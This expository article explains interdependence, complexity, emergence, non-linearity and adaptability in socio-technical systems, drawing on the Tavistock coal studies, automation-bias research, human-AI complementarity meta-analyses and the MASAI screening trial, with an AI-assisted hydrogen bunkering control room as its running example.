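# Five attributes of socio-technical systems: interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability

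## Socio-technical systems and where the five attributes come from

A socio-technical system consists of people, the technology they work with and the organisation around them, which together serve one purpose and are studied as a single system. The idea developed around 1950 in British coal mines, where output had not kept pace with new machinery. Safety researchers later used it to explain accidents in places such as nuclear power stations and railways, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) name five attributes of socio-technical systems (interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability) and argue that work in which AI assists human operators has all five.

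Their case is a control room for liquid-hydrogen bunkering (fuelling a ship). Leaked hydrogen can burn once its concentration in air passes the lower flammability limit, and at that point an automatic emergency shutdown stops the transfer. An AI system reads the sensors and predicts whether the gas will pass the limit in 200 seconds. If there is a warning, the people in the control room can act early enough to avoid the shutdown.

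Flehmig and colleagues use several safety terms without defining them, so it helps to fix their meaning on this example. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the process; in other settings that is a pilot, a clinician or an air traffic controller. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a cloud of hydrogen near the ship. An accident is an event in which harm does occur: the cloud meets a spark and someone gets hurt. A safety barrier is a technical or human measure meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident, so the automatic shutdown is one, and so is the operator who closes a valve in time. An AI-assisted operation is work in which an AI system predicts, warns or recommends and a human operator decides or acts. (An AI system that closed the valve by itself would fall outside the term.)

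### Parts, purpose and boundary

The Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Systems and Systems Thinking* (2023), a textbook chapter for safety professionals, follows the systems scientist Donella Meadows in defining a system as elements, connections between them, and a function or purpose. In the chapter's example, lecturers, students and laboratories are the elements of a university, but they form a university only because the lecturers teach the students and use the laboratories for a purpose.

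A system also has a boundary, which the analyst draws between the system and its environment. For the hydrogen control room, the boundary could include only the operators, their screens and the AI system, or also the company that wrote the bunkering procedure and the supplier that trained the model. The choice matters because an investigation that looks only inside the control room will miss any causes outside it. Researchers have not settled where to draw the boundary. *Sociotechnical approaches to workplace safety* (Robertson, Hettinger and colleagues, 2015), which reports on a conference of 26 specialists, lists the need to define system boundaries among the gaps in the field's methods. Flehmig and colleagues count the external environment as part of the system, whereas Carayon, Hancock and colleagues (2015), in *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*, treat it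 as outside the system but interacting with it.

Carayon and colleagues divide a socio-technical system into a technology sub-system and a social one. The technology sub-system includes the organisation of work as well as machines and tools, while the social sub-system includes individuals, teams and the need for coordination. Flehmig and colleagues treat organisation as a third part. The choice between these classifications matters little as long as organisation is included.

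*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), a history by one of the theory's founders, reserves the term "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output. Trist takes this definition from his colleague Fred Emery. A coal mine qualifies because it can produce nothing without its equipment. A political party doesn't, because its business is with values and power and it could continue without its computers. Hospitals belong to both kinds of organisation, which Trist thought explained why some of their dilemmas are so hard.

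### The coal-mining studies

Eric Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which began its mining research in 1949. Coal was then Britain's chief source of power, but the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent among those who stayed.

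Before mechanisation, small groups of miners dug short stretches of coal face by hand. Each group managed itself and was responsible for the entire cycle of work. Mechanisation brought the longwall method, in which a much larger crew works a long, continuous face. One unit that the Tavistock team later measured had two faces of 80 yards each, with a tunnel between them. Its cycle took three shifts, and each shift had to work with the conditions the previous one had left. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and others drilled the coal and broke it from the face with explosives. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they went. Then pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward while stonemen extended the tunnels, and the cutting could start again.

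Under the conventional arrangement, each man had one task and supervisors took over coordinating the tasks, using methods that Trist says became coercive. The field's founding paper, Trist and Bamforth's *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), examined this arrangement. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a commentary on the paper by Talking About Organizations, summarizes its theme as a technological change that broke up the social structure of the workers who should have gained from it.

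Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the institute was training for fieldwork, came across a new seam, the Haighmoor, on a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. The men there had gone back to something like the old way of working, at a higher level of mechanisation. Fairly autonomous groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. The regional coal board, which wanted tighter managerial control, refused to let the research continue and objected to any reference to the seam in the 1951 paper. The paper therefore mostly described the arrangement that was failing and included little about the one that had excited the researchers.

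Quantitative evidence came later, from the Durham coalfield. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall units in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. One unit was organised conventionally, while in the other, which the miners called "composite", the men had formed a single team that rotated through tasks and shifts and split one pay packet equally.

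| Measure | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separate work groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Possible shifts lost to absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Possible shifts lost to absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Productivity as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

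The way management paid each group explains the conventional figures. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not much care if they left coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, so they gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the pullers, who left old supports in the path of the cutting machine. Nobody objected to clearing up after another group, because it earned extra money. Trist and colleagues call this extra work "made work" and estimate that it took up a quarter of all face time. The cycle as a whole kept stalling, even though each group did reasonably well by its own measure.

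The comparison covers only two crews, and nobody assigned the men to them at random. Pay also changed along with organisation. On the composite face, 42 per cent of possible earnings depended on the team's output, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from self-management and how much from the shared incentive. The seams differed in thickness too, so the researchers compared each face with its own estimated potential instead of comparing tonnage directly.

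### Joint optimisation

Trist concluded from these studies that a work organisation should seek the best match between its social and technical sides. Emery later coined the phrase "joint optimisation", which means designing the two together instead of perfecting one and fitting the other to it. He coined it in connection with the Norwegian Industrial Democracy project, which began in 1962, when Norwegian employers and unions asked for help with a sudden demand for workers' control.

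In the reasoning Trist reports, equipment obeys the laws of natural science, but people have purposes and do not obey such laws. Neither can turn an input into an output without the other, so their joint performance is what matters, and the best machine for one way of organising the crew may be a poor machine for another. Optimising only the technical or only the social side therefore tends to get less out of the whole system. In the mines, engineers had designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and management expected better wages and kinder supervision to make up for any harm to the men.

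The Durham comparison supports only half of this. Both crews used the same cutting technology but organised themselves around it differently. That is good evidence that the machinery did not dictate the organisation (managers had a choice, though many denied it), but nobody in the comparison redesigned the machinery to suit the people.

Robertson and colleagues describe joint optimisation more practically, as continually assessing the trade-offs between decisions about staff and decisions about technology. They attribute the disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India partly to such a failure, in which the company cut the workforce deeply and its technical and human resources no longer matched.

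In Norway, the researchers first found that placing workers' representatives on company boards had no effect on performance or on alienation on the shop floor. They then applied the theory by redesigning the work itself in four field experiments, three of which lasted. The results did not spread through Norwegian industry as the team had expected, but Sweden took up the approach and had between 500 and 1,000 projects under way by 1973. A 1982 review covered 134 applications of the theory, and by then most of the published results were successes. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) noted that the average gain in organisational effectiveness was still very uncertain despite these successes, and based its own estimate on 17 studies. Failed projects are also probably published less often than successful ones, so the published record is likely to overstate how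 often the theory worked.

There were also doubts about the principles. *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978) re-examined the original case studies and concluded that the "autonomous" groups had limited autonomy, which was subordinate to particular economic objectives. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray found that group autonomy in British mining survived a series of attacks by management and ended only with full automation, which came with surveillance systems that made the work process transparent.

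### From work design to accidents

Trist said that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on the fit between people and equipment. The mining studies treat safety as a welcome by-product. Safety became the main subject through a second idea, which was there from the start.

An open system takes in materials, energy or information from its environment, transforms them and sends something back, and must keep itself in a steady state while the environment changes. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy published a paper on such systems in 1950, just as the Tavistock group was developing its own concept. The paper drew the group's attention to self-regulation and to relations with the outside world. A coal face is open in this sense because a shortage of tubs at the pit shaft stops the filling underground.

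Systems theory also questioned the usual method of analysis, which is to break a system into parts and study each one separately. Carayon and colleagues explain that this method assumes the parts work independently, so that findings about each part still hold when the parts are combined. They argue that this assumption fails badly in socio-technical systems because some properties, including safety, arise only when the parts interact. They therefore define workplace safety as the degree to which a whole work system protects against harm. A clean accident record does not prove that a workplace is safe, since the record may be due more to luck or to how the firm collects its injury data.

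Robertson and colleagues see this change of view as part of a longer history, in which safety specialists concentrated on the technology until the Second World War. In the "age of human factors" that followed, they studied the capabilities and limits of the people using it. Later, failures of whole complex systems turned attention to the organisation as well. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety traces a line from Trist and Bamforth through three later models of accidents. Jens Rasmussen's 1997 framework covers every level from the shop floor up to government, Nancy Leveson's 2004 model treats safety as a problem of control, and Sidney Dekker's 2011 account describes how organisations drift into failure.

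Carayon and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary to distinguish workplace safety (injuries to workers) from system safety (the integrity of a power plant or an oil rig), because a catastrophe harms workers too. This seems a little hasty, because the Durham figures count shifts that individual miners lost after accidents, and a pit could lose few shifts this way and still be heading for an explosion. The coal studies make it plausible that the organisation of work affects safety, but they cannot show that a well-matched system is protected against rare disasters. Evidence for that has to come from accident research.

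### The list of five

Several of the five attributes had already been described as properties of open systems. A chapter from the Australian Institute of Health & Safety reproduces a list by the systems theorist Lars Skyttner that begins with the interdependence of components and also includes "holism", meaning emergent properties that cannot be identified from the components alone. The chapter explains that systems can adapt because of the listed properties, particularly having more than one route to the same goal. Non-linearity is not on Skyttner's list, but the chapter describes the interactions that produce accidents as non-linear.

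Flehmig and colleagues credit their list to *Safety Causation Analysis in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), a textbook edited by Esmaeil Zarei whose opening chapter has open systems theory among its keywords. They write that they chose the textbook to identify the key attributes, so the book itself may not settle on exactly these five. Another chapter, *Systems thinking in safety causation analysis in sociotechnical systems* (Ghasemi, Zarei and colleagues, 2024), has ten tenets, of which only emergence shares a name with one of the five attributes. Flehmig and colleagues used the list to test whether AI-assisted operations are socio-technical systems before proposing a new variable for the risk equation. The definitions below follow their wording, which may differ from Zarei's.

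- Interdependence: interactions between the social and the technical parts generate the system's behaviour.
- Complexity: the system has many interconnected parts with feedback loops, chains of effects that return to their starting point and strengthen or dampen the original change.
- Emergence: interactions between parts give rise to new and unanticipated behaviour, so that nobody can predict certain accidents by analysing the parts in isolation.
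- Non-linearity: effects are out of proportion to their causes, and a minor disturbance can have major consequences.
- Adaptability: the system can adjust to changes in its environment, its technology and the needs of the organisation.

The other definitions depend largely on interdependence. Complexity and emergence, as defined, both presuppose parts that already affect one another. If the operators in the hydrogen control room ignored the AI system, and nothing they did affected it, the room would contain two separate systems and the other definitions would barely apply.

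## Interdependence between people, machines and organisations

Interdependence means that social and technical parts produce a system's behaviour together. Flehmig and colleagues illustrate this with an AI alert that directly triggers an operator's action in a control room. In the hydrogen example, the AI system cannot close a valve, and the operator has no reason to close one until the forecast arrives. Closing the valve early therefore requires both, so tests of the operator and the AI system separately would never show it.

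The definition of interdependence covers two surgeons at one operating table as well as two hospitals that share a blood bank but never speak to each other. An older classification from organisation theory helps distinguish such different cases.

### Thompson's three forms

In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three forms of interdependence by how the output of one unit affects another.

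- Pooled: the units have no direct dealings, but each contributes to the same whole and relies on it. Two hydrogen terminals that share a maintenance crew are an example.
- Sequential: one unit's output is the next unit's input. On the longwall coal face, the fillers could not start until the cuttermen had undercut the coal.
- Reciprocal: each unit's output is an input for the other. An airline's mechanics hand serviceable aircraft to the flight crews, who later hand back aircraft that need maintenance.

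Thompson matched each form of interdependence with a way of coordinating work. Pooled interdependence needs only standard rules, sequential needs a plan that fixes order and timing, and reciprocal needs mutual adjustment, in which people exchange information and change what they do as they work.

A single AI alert and the operator's response to it have sequential interdependence, since the AI system's output is the operator's input. Over a whole bunkering operation the interdependence is reciprocal, because once the operator closes the valve, less hydrogen escapes, the sensors send different readings and the next forecast changes. If several ports buy the same model, they also have pooled interdependence, because one flaw in its training would affect them all.

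A company that notices only the sequence will probably coordinate it with a plan: when the warning appears, close the valve. Such a plan is no help to an operator who knows that a sensor is faulty and has no means of correcting the reading. (How quickly one change forces the next is a separate property, coupling, which is central to Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.)

### What each party must observe, predict and direct

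In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) consider Thompson's forms of interdependence relevant to human-machine work but too coarse to describe a person and a machine working closely on one task. They propose coactive design instead, a method for building robots that work with people.

The method starts from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do something competently alone. A party that lacks a required capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets them. Others are "soft" opportunities to do the job better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams often differ from good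 ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

Meeting one dependency tends to create another. A guide dog solves a blind person's navigation problem, but the person must now control where the dog goes. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts gas concentrations gives the operator the new job of judging the forecasts.

Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. All three apply in both directions. For the hydrogen control room, they might look like this:

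| Requirement | What the operator needs | What the AI system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The sensor readings behind a forecast, and a sign when a sensor has failed | Data on which valves are shut and which sensors are under repair |
| Predict | Knowledge of when warnings appear and in which conditions the system tends to miss gas | An estimate of how long operators take to respond, so that warnings come early enough |
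| Direct | A way to correct a faulty input and request a new forecast | An alarm that operators will notice and act on |

To find the requirements systematically, a designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the task into steps, lists the capacities each step requires, and sets out the possible teams, with one party performing the step and the others in support. The designer then rates each party by colour. For the performer, green means it can do the step alone, yellow that it can do it but not completely reliably, orange that it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. For a supporter, red means it cannot help, orange that its help is necessary, yellow that its help would improve reliability, and green that its help would improve efficiency.

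Johnson and colleagues apply the table to an earlier project by the roboticist Terrence Fong, in which a robot could avoid obstacles but could not always judge whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help with that judgement, so the robot gets a yellow rating as performer and the person gets one as supporter. The person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer must change where the robot goes (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it drives on (predictability). Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question.

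The team tried the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where an operator had to guide a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as attaching a hose to a tap. The team first automated grasping the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This often failed because, as the table showed, the robot could not verify its own grasp and the recording had taken away the operator's chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the recording and preview each action. Any failure still meant starting again with a new recording, so the team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

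Johnson's team used 50 such recordings in the five competition runs with the hose, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through one convenient display and the rest through clumsier joint-by-joint control, without which three of the five runs would have failed. The team came first among 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. A competition win is weak evidence for a design method, since the winners may have been better engineers, but the failed recording illustrates how automating a step can remove a check that nobody had written down.

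### Shared misses

A second check adds protection only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system misses 5 per cent of hazards, the operator misses 10 per cent, and either can prevent an accident by detecting the hazard. The chance that both miss a hazard is 5 per cent multiplied by the operator's miss rate for hazards that the AI system has already missed, and that rate may not be 10 per cent.

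If an AI system misses 5 per cent of cases, its operator misses 10 per cent, and their misses are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of cases. If the operator instead misses 60 per cent of the cases the AI system misses, both fail in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 per cent of cases, six times as often.

| Out of 10,000 hazards | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the AI system | 500 | 500 |
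| Missed by the operator | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by both | 50 | 300 |
| Missed by the operator among the 9,500 that the AI system catches | 950 (10%) | 700 (7.4%) |

The top two rows are identical, so a safety assessor who tested the operator and the AI system separately could not tell the two situations apart. A fairly modest correlation of 0.38 between the two sets of misses is enough to produce the difference. If the operator still missed 60 per cent of whatever the AI system missed, a better model would have to cut the AI system's miss rate from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent to make the pair as safe as the independent one. If the operator missed everything that the AI system missed, having an operator would add no protection.

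People and machines can miss the same problem because they draw on the same information. A failed hydrogen sensor leaves a blank both in the model's input and on the operator's screen. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where human and machine judgements may both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much this matters for someone who doesn't know how good the AI's predictions are. In their model, a person and an AI system each predict an unknown quantity with some error. The person wants a rule for using the AI's prediction that is sure not to do worse than ignoring it, and that sometimes does better, whatever the AI's true quality within the range the person considers possible. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated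 or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, it exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's predictions that is error),

where γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) For a person whose predictions are one-fifth error, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. The condition gets stricter as the person gets better, so a skilled person can safely use the AI only if the two share very little error. Someone who knew exactly how the two predictions related to the truth would not have this problem and could benefit from any new information in the AI's prediction.

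Byun and Wilder compared human predictions with those of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. The humans' and models' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Because these were forecasts rather than hazard warnings, the size of the correlation may not carry over to a control room, but the result suggests that independence is a poor default assumption.

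Users seem to assume that an AI's predictions are independent of their own judgement, even when they are not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

### Automation bias

The operator and the AI system also miss the same things because the machine influences the person. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, means following automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the automation gave no alert. Because of this bias, an operator with a 10 per cent miss rate can end up missing most of what the AI system misses.

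*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which established their credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

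So even the most experienced group erred in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion, close to the 60 per cent in the invented calculation. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

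More recent trials with working LLMs are less alarming, although most did not include planted errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, an LLM system, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They caught most of the hallucinations, and together with AMIE they made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which a doctor can check against the record in seconds. The 6.5 per cent figure leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists did not notice, which are the ones that matter for calculating shared misses.

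Ease of checking may explain much of the difference between the two results. The review of medical education reports that people defer more readily to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Expertise also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a prospective study from 2025, an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers from the model markedly reduced the gain.

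The timing of advice could also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient, and reports a signal of overreliance. A doctor who hears a diagnosis before forming one has less chance of reaching an independent view, so this design seems likely to increase the number of diagnoses that both doctor and system miss. Proving this would require a comparison with advice given later.

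All these studies mainly concern people who received advice. In the hydrogen control room, the more dangerous case is when the AI system fails to give a warning and the operator assumes nothing is wrong, because, unlike with a mistaken diagnosis, the operator has nothing on the screen to examine.

### When the pair outperforms its members

A person and an AI system working together should outperform either one alone if they have different weaknesses and each defers to the other at the right times. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests this with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported in 74 papers selected from the 5,126 screened. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments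 yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
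| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. These losses occurred in tasks that involved choosing between options, and most operations in which an AI system issues a warning and an operator decides are tasks of this kind.

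Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that compared people, an AI, and people using the AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

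If the errors had been independent, at least one member of each pair would have been right about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. The bird watchers came fairly close to those figures, but the review readers fell 19 percentage points short. The shortfall also shows that the calculation of shared misses is simplified, because it assumes that one correct detection is enough. That holds if the operator acts on every warning, but false alarms cost money, and an operator who has to choose which warnings to believe can dismiss a correct one.

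In over 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average effect of −0.23 does not predict the result in any particular control room. The analysis included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, which excluded work they can only do together. It therefore arguably does not cover an operator who cannot forecast gas concentrations at all.

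Trials differ on whether people working with a large language model (LLM) diagnose more accurately than the LLM alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent, physicians without it 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone 92 per cent. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from 2026, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the LLM alone.

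Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that are almost all new. Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Performance was better where people and AI divided the work, but other features of those experiments may explain this. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures need independent confirmation. The update also excludes simple predictive models, so the older analysis is probably the better guide for a gas-forecasting system.

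Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimism comes partly from how researchers designed the experiments. They found that a typical study among the 74 in the 2024 analysis was a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those (*g* = +0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), although neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output (+0.30 with feedback, against −0.31 without).

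None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so this too is only a correlation. A causal effect is plausible, though, because people can't learn when to distrust an adviser without finding out when the adviser was wrong. This is a problem for safety work, because when an operator closes a valve after a warning, nobody learns whether the gas would have reached the limit. Misses are also rare, and operators may hear of one only after an accident. The typical experiment may resemble a control room more closely than Berger and colleagues' optimism suggests.

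### Redesigning the work around the AI: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an AI system that both advised radiologists and determined how many of them read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two arms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every examination. In the other arm, the AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, along with marks on suspicious areas in high-risk examinations.

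This allocation deliberately makes the human check depend on the AI system. If the system gives a cancer a low score, the woman also loses her second reader, which makes the cancer more likely to be missed. But the allocation lets radiologists concentrate on the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many cancers are missed, which the trial assessed through its main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers found between one screening and the next, and they include those that both the AI system and the radiologist missed, as well as some that were not yet visible.

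The trial team reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44 per cent fewer readings than the standard arm, which detected 5.0. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it did.

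This is the best evidence here that an organisation can make operators depend on an AI system without causing more joint failures. It fits the hint from the meta-analyses that dividing the work works better than having both parties do all of it. But MASAI's AI arm differed from the other arm in both how many radiologists read each woman's images and what those radiologists saw, so the results cannot separate the effect of the allocation from that of the advice, or show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer.

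### The organisation behind the pair

Apart from MASAI, these studies mostly examine one person and one AI system. The experimenter chooses the task, sets the error rate and decides what the participant sees. In a workplace, managers and suppliers make those choices and may change them. In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, Xu and Gao (2024) argue that human-centred AI in general also concentrates on individual human-AI systems and does not deal with the organisation systematically. They take up a proposal by Herrmann and colleagues for "keeping the organization in the loop" alongside the individual human.

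Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *Striving for safety*, extend the analysis to organisations with the ideas of observability, the ability to monitor the system's state, and controllability, the ability to change it. Both closely resemble Johnson's ideas. Every level from the shop floor to the regulator has some observability and some controllability, but no level can see everything. Almost every decision also communicates something to the people it affects.

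Their main case is the Millstone nuclear power station in the United States. From the 1980s, cost pressure led staff to work closer to the safety margins while maintenance backlogs grew. The national regulator was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees. In 1996, while *Time* magazine was preparing a story about the harassment of workers who raised concerns, the regulator put the station on its watch list. It later ordered the owners to show that all three reactors complied with their licences before restarting them. A new head of the nuclear programme then disciplined the manager of the oversight department over long-standing problems. Many employees saw this as an attack on independent oversight, the opposite of what he intended.

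A hydrogen terminal could easily repeat that mistake. If a manager reprimands an operator for stopping a transfer over what turned out to be a false alarm, everyone in the control room learns from it how to treat the next warning. Their miss rate could then change even though the AI system, the screens and the training stayed the same. None of the experiments would have detected this, because a participant in a single session of 30 trials has no manager or past reprimands to consider.

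Flach and colleagues' other case, about slippery floors in fast-food restaurants, illustrates the problem of feedback. Of 36 restaurants in a study by Verma and colleagues, 25 used an enzyme-based floor cleaner that works only with cold water. Most people assume that hot water cleans better, and 62 per cent of the employees who used the cleaner reported using warm or hot water. A single restaurant has too few falls for staff to notice a pattern, and any one fall is easy to blame on carelessness. Researchers could see the problem only when they combined data from many restaurants.

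The leaks an AI system misses are likely to be spread just as thinly across control rooms. One control room might miss a leak every few years and blame a bad sensor or a tired operator. A company that ran 20 control rooms, or a supplier whose model was used in all of them, could find out which leaks the model tends to miss and tell operators to watch for those.

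## Complexity in safety-critical work

Flehmig and colleagues call a system complex if it has many interconnected parts with feedback loops. For an AI-assisted operation, they list the AI system, the operator's thinking, team procedures and regulations as the parts. The staff of a single control room, however careful, see too few missed leaks to find a pattern in them. Complexity theorists regard this limit as normal for anyone who works inside a large system.

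Almost any workplace is complex by that definition, so the word needs a narrower meaning before it is much use in safety work.

### Complex and complicated

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. A jet airliner is complicated. It has so many parts that perhaps no one person understands all of it, but engineers can take it apart, reassemble it and describe in principle how it works. Once an airline flies it, it becomes part of a complex system. Its safety then also depends on influences that no engineering specification covers: how tired the crew are, whether a junior pilot will contradict the captain, how well people trained in different countries understand one another, and how far everyday practice has moved from the written procedure.

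The distinction affects what an investigator should look for. When a complicated machine fails, some part has usually broken, and finding that part explains the failure. Dekker and colleagues argue that investigators also look for a broken part when a complex system fails, and that they tend to settle on a person. They cite Holden's analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96 per cent of the accidents in large part to the flight crew, and in 81 per cent they reported no cause other than people. The figures show how rarely investigators looked for causes mainly outside the cockpit, though they can't show that the investigators were wrong, because crews do make mistakes.

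### Cilliers's characteristics

Complexity has proved hard to define, and in 1998 Paul Cilliers, a philosopher and one of the three authors, described it through a set of characteristics instead. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety explains them for workplaces:

- There are many parts, and they keep affecting one another. A large number of parts is not enough by itself.
- The interactions are plentiful, and a small event can have a large effect.
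- Most interactions are short-range. Few workers ever deal with the chief executive, but they deal with a supervisor, who deals with a manager, so influence can still travel far in a few steps.
- Effects loop back to where they started, directly or through other parts.
- The system is open to its environment, which makes its boundary hard to draw.
- Each part responds to local information and does not comprehend the whole.
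- The system never settles, and it stops working without constant input.
- The system has a history, and past decisions help to determine what it does now.

Local knowledge is probably the most important of these for safety. In the hydrogen control room, an operator may know that one sensor reads low in the cold, the maintenance planner may know that its replacement is late, and the supplier may know that the model was trained on few winter leaks. Each fact seems minor to the person who knows it, and nobody has a reason to put the three together. Dekker and colleagues hold that no part of a complex system can represent the complexity of the whole. So a head office that collects every report still works from a simplified picture, though perhaps a much better one than anyone had before.

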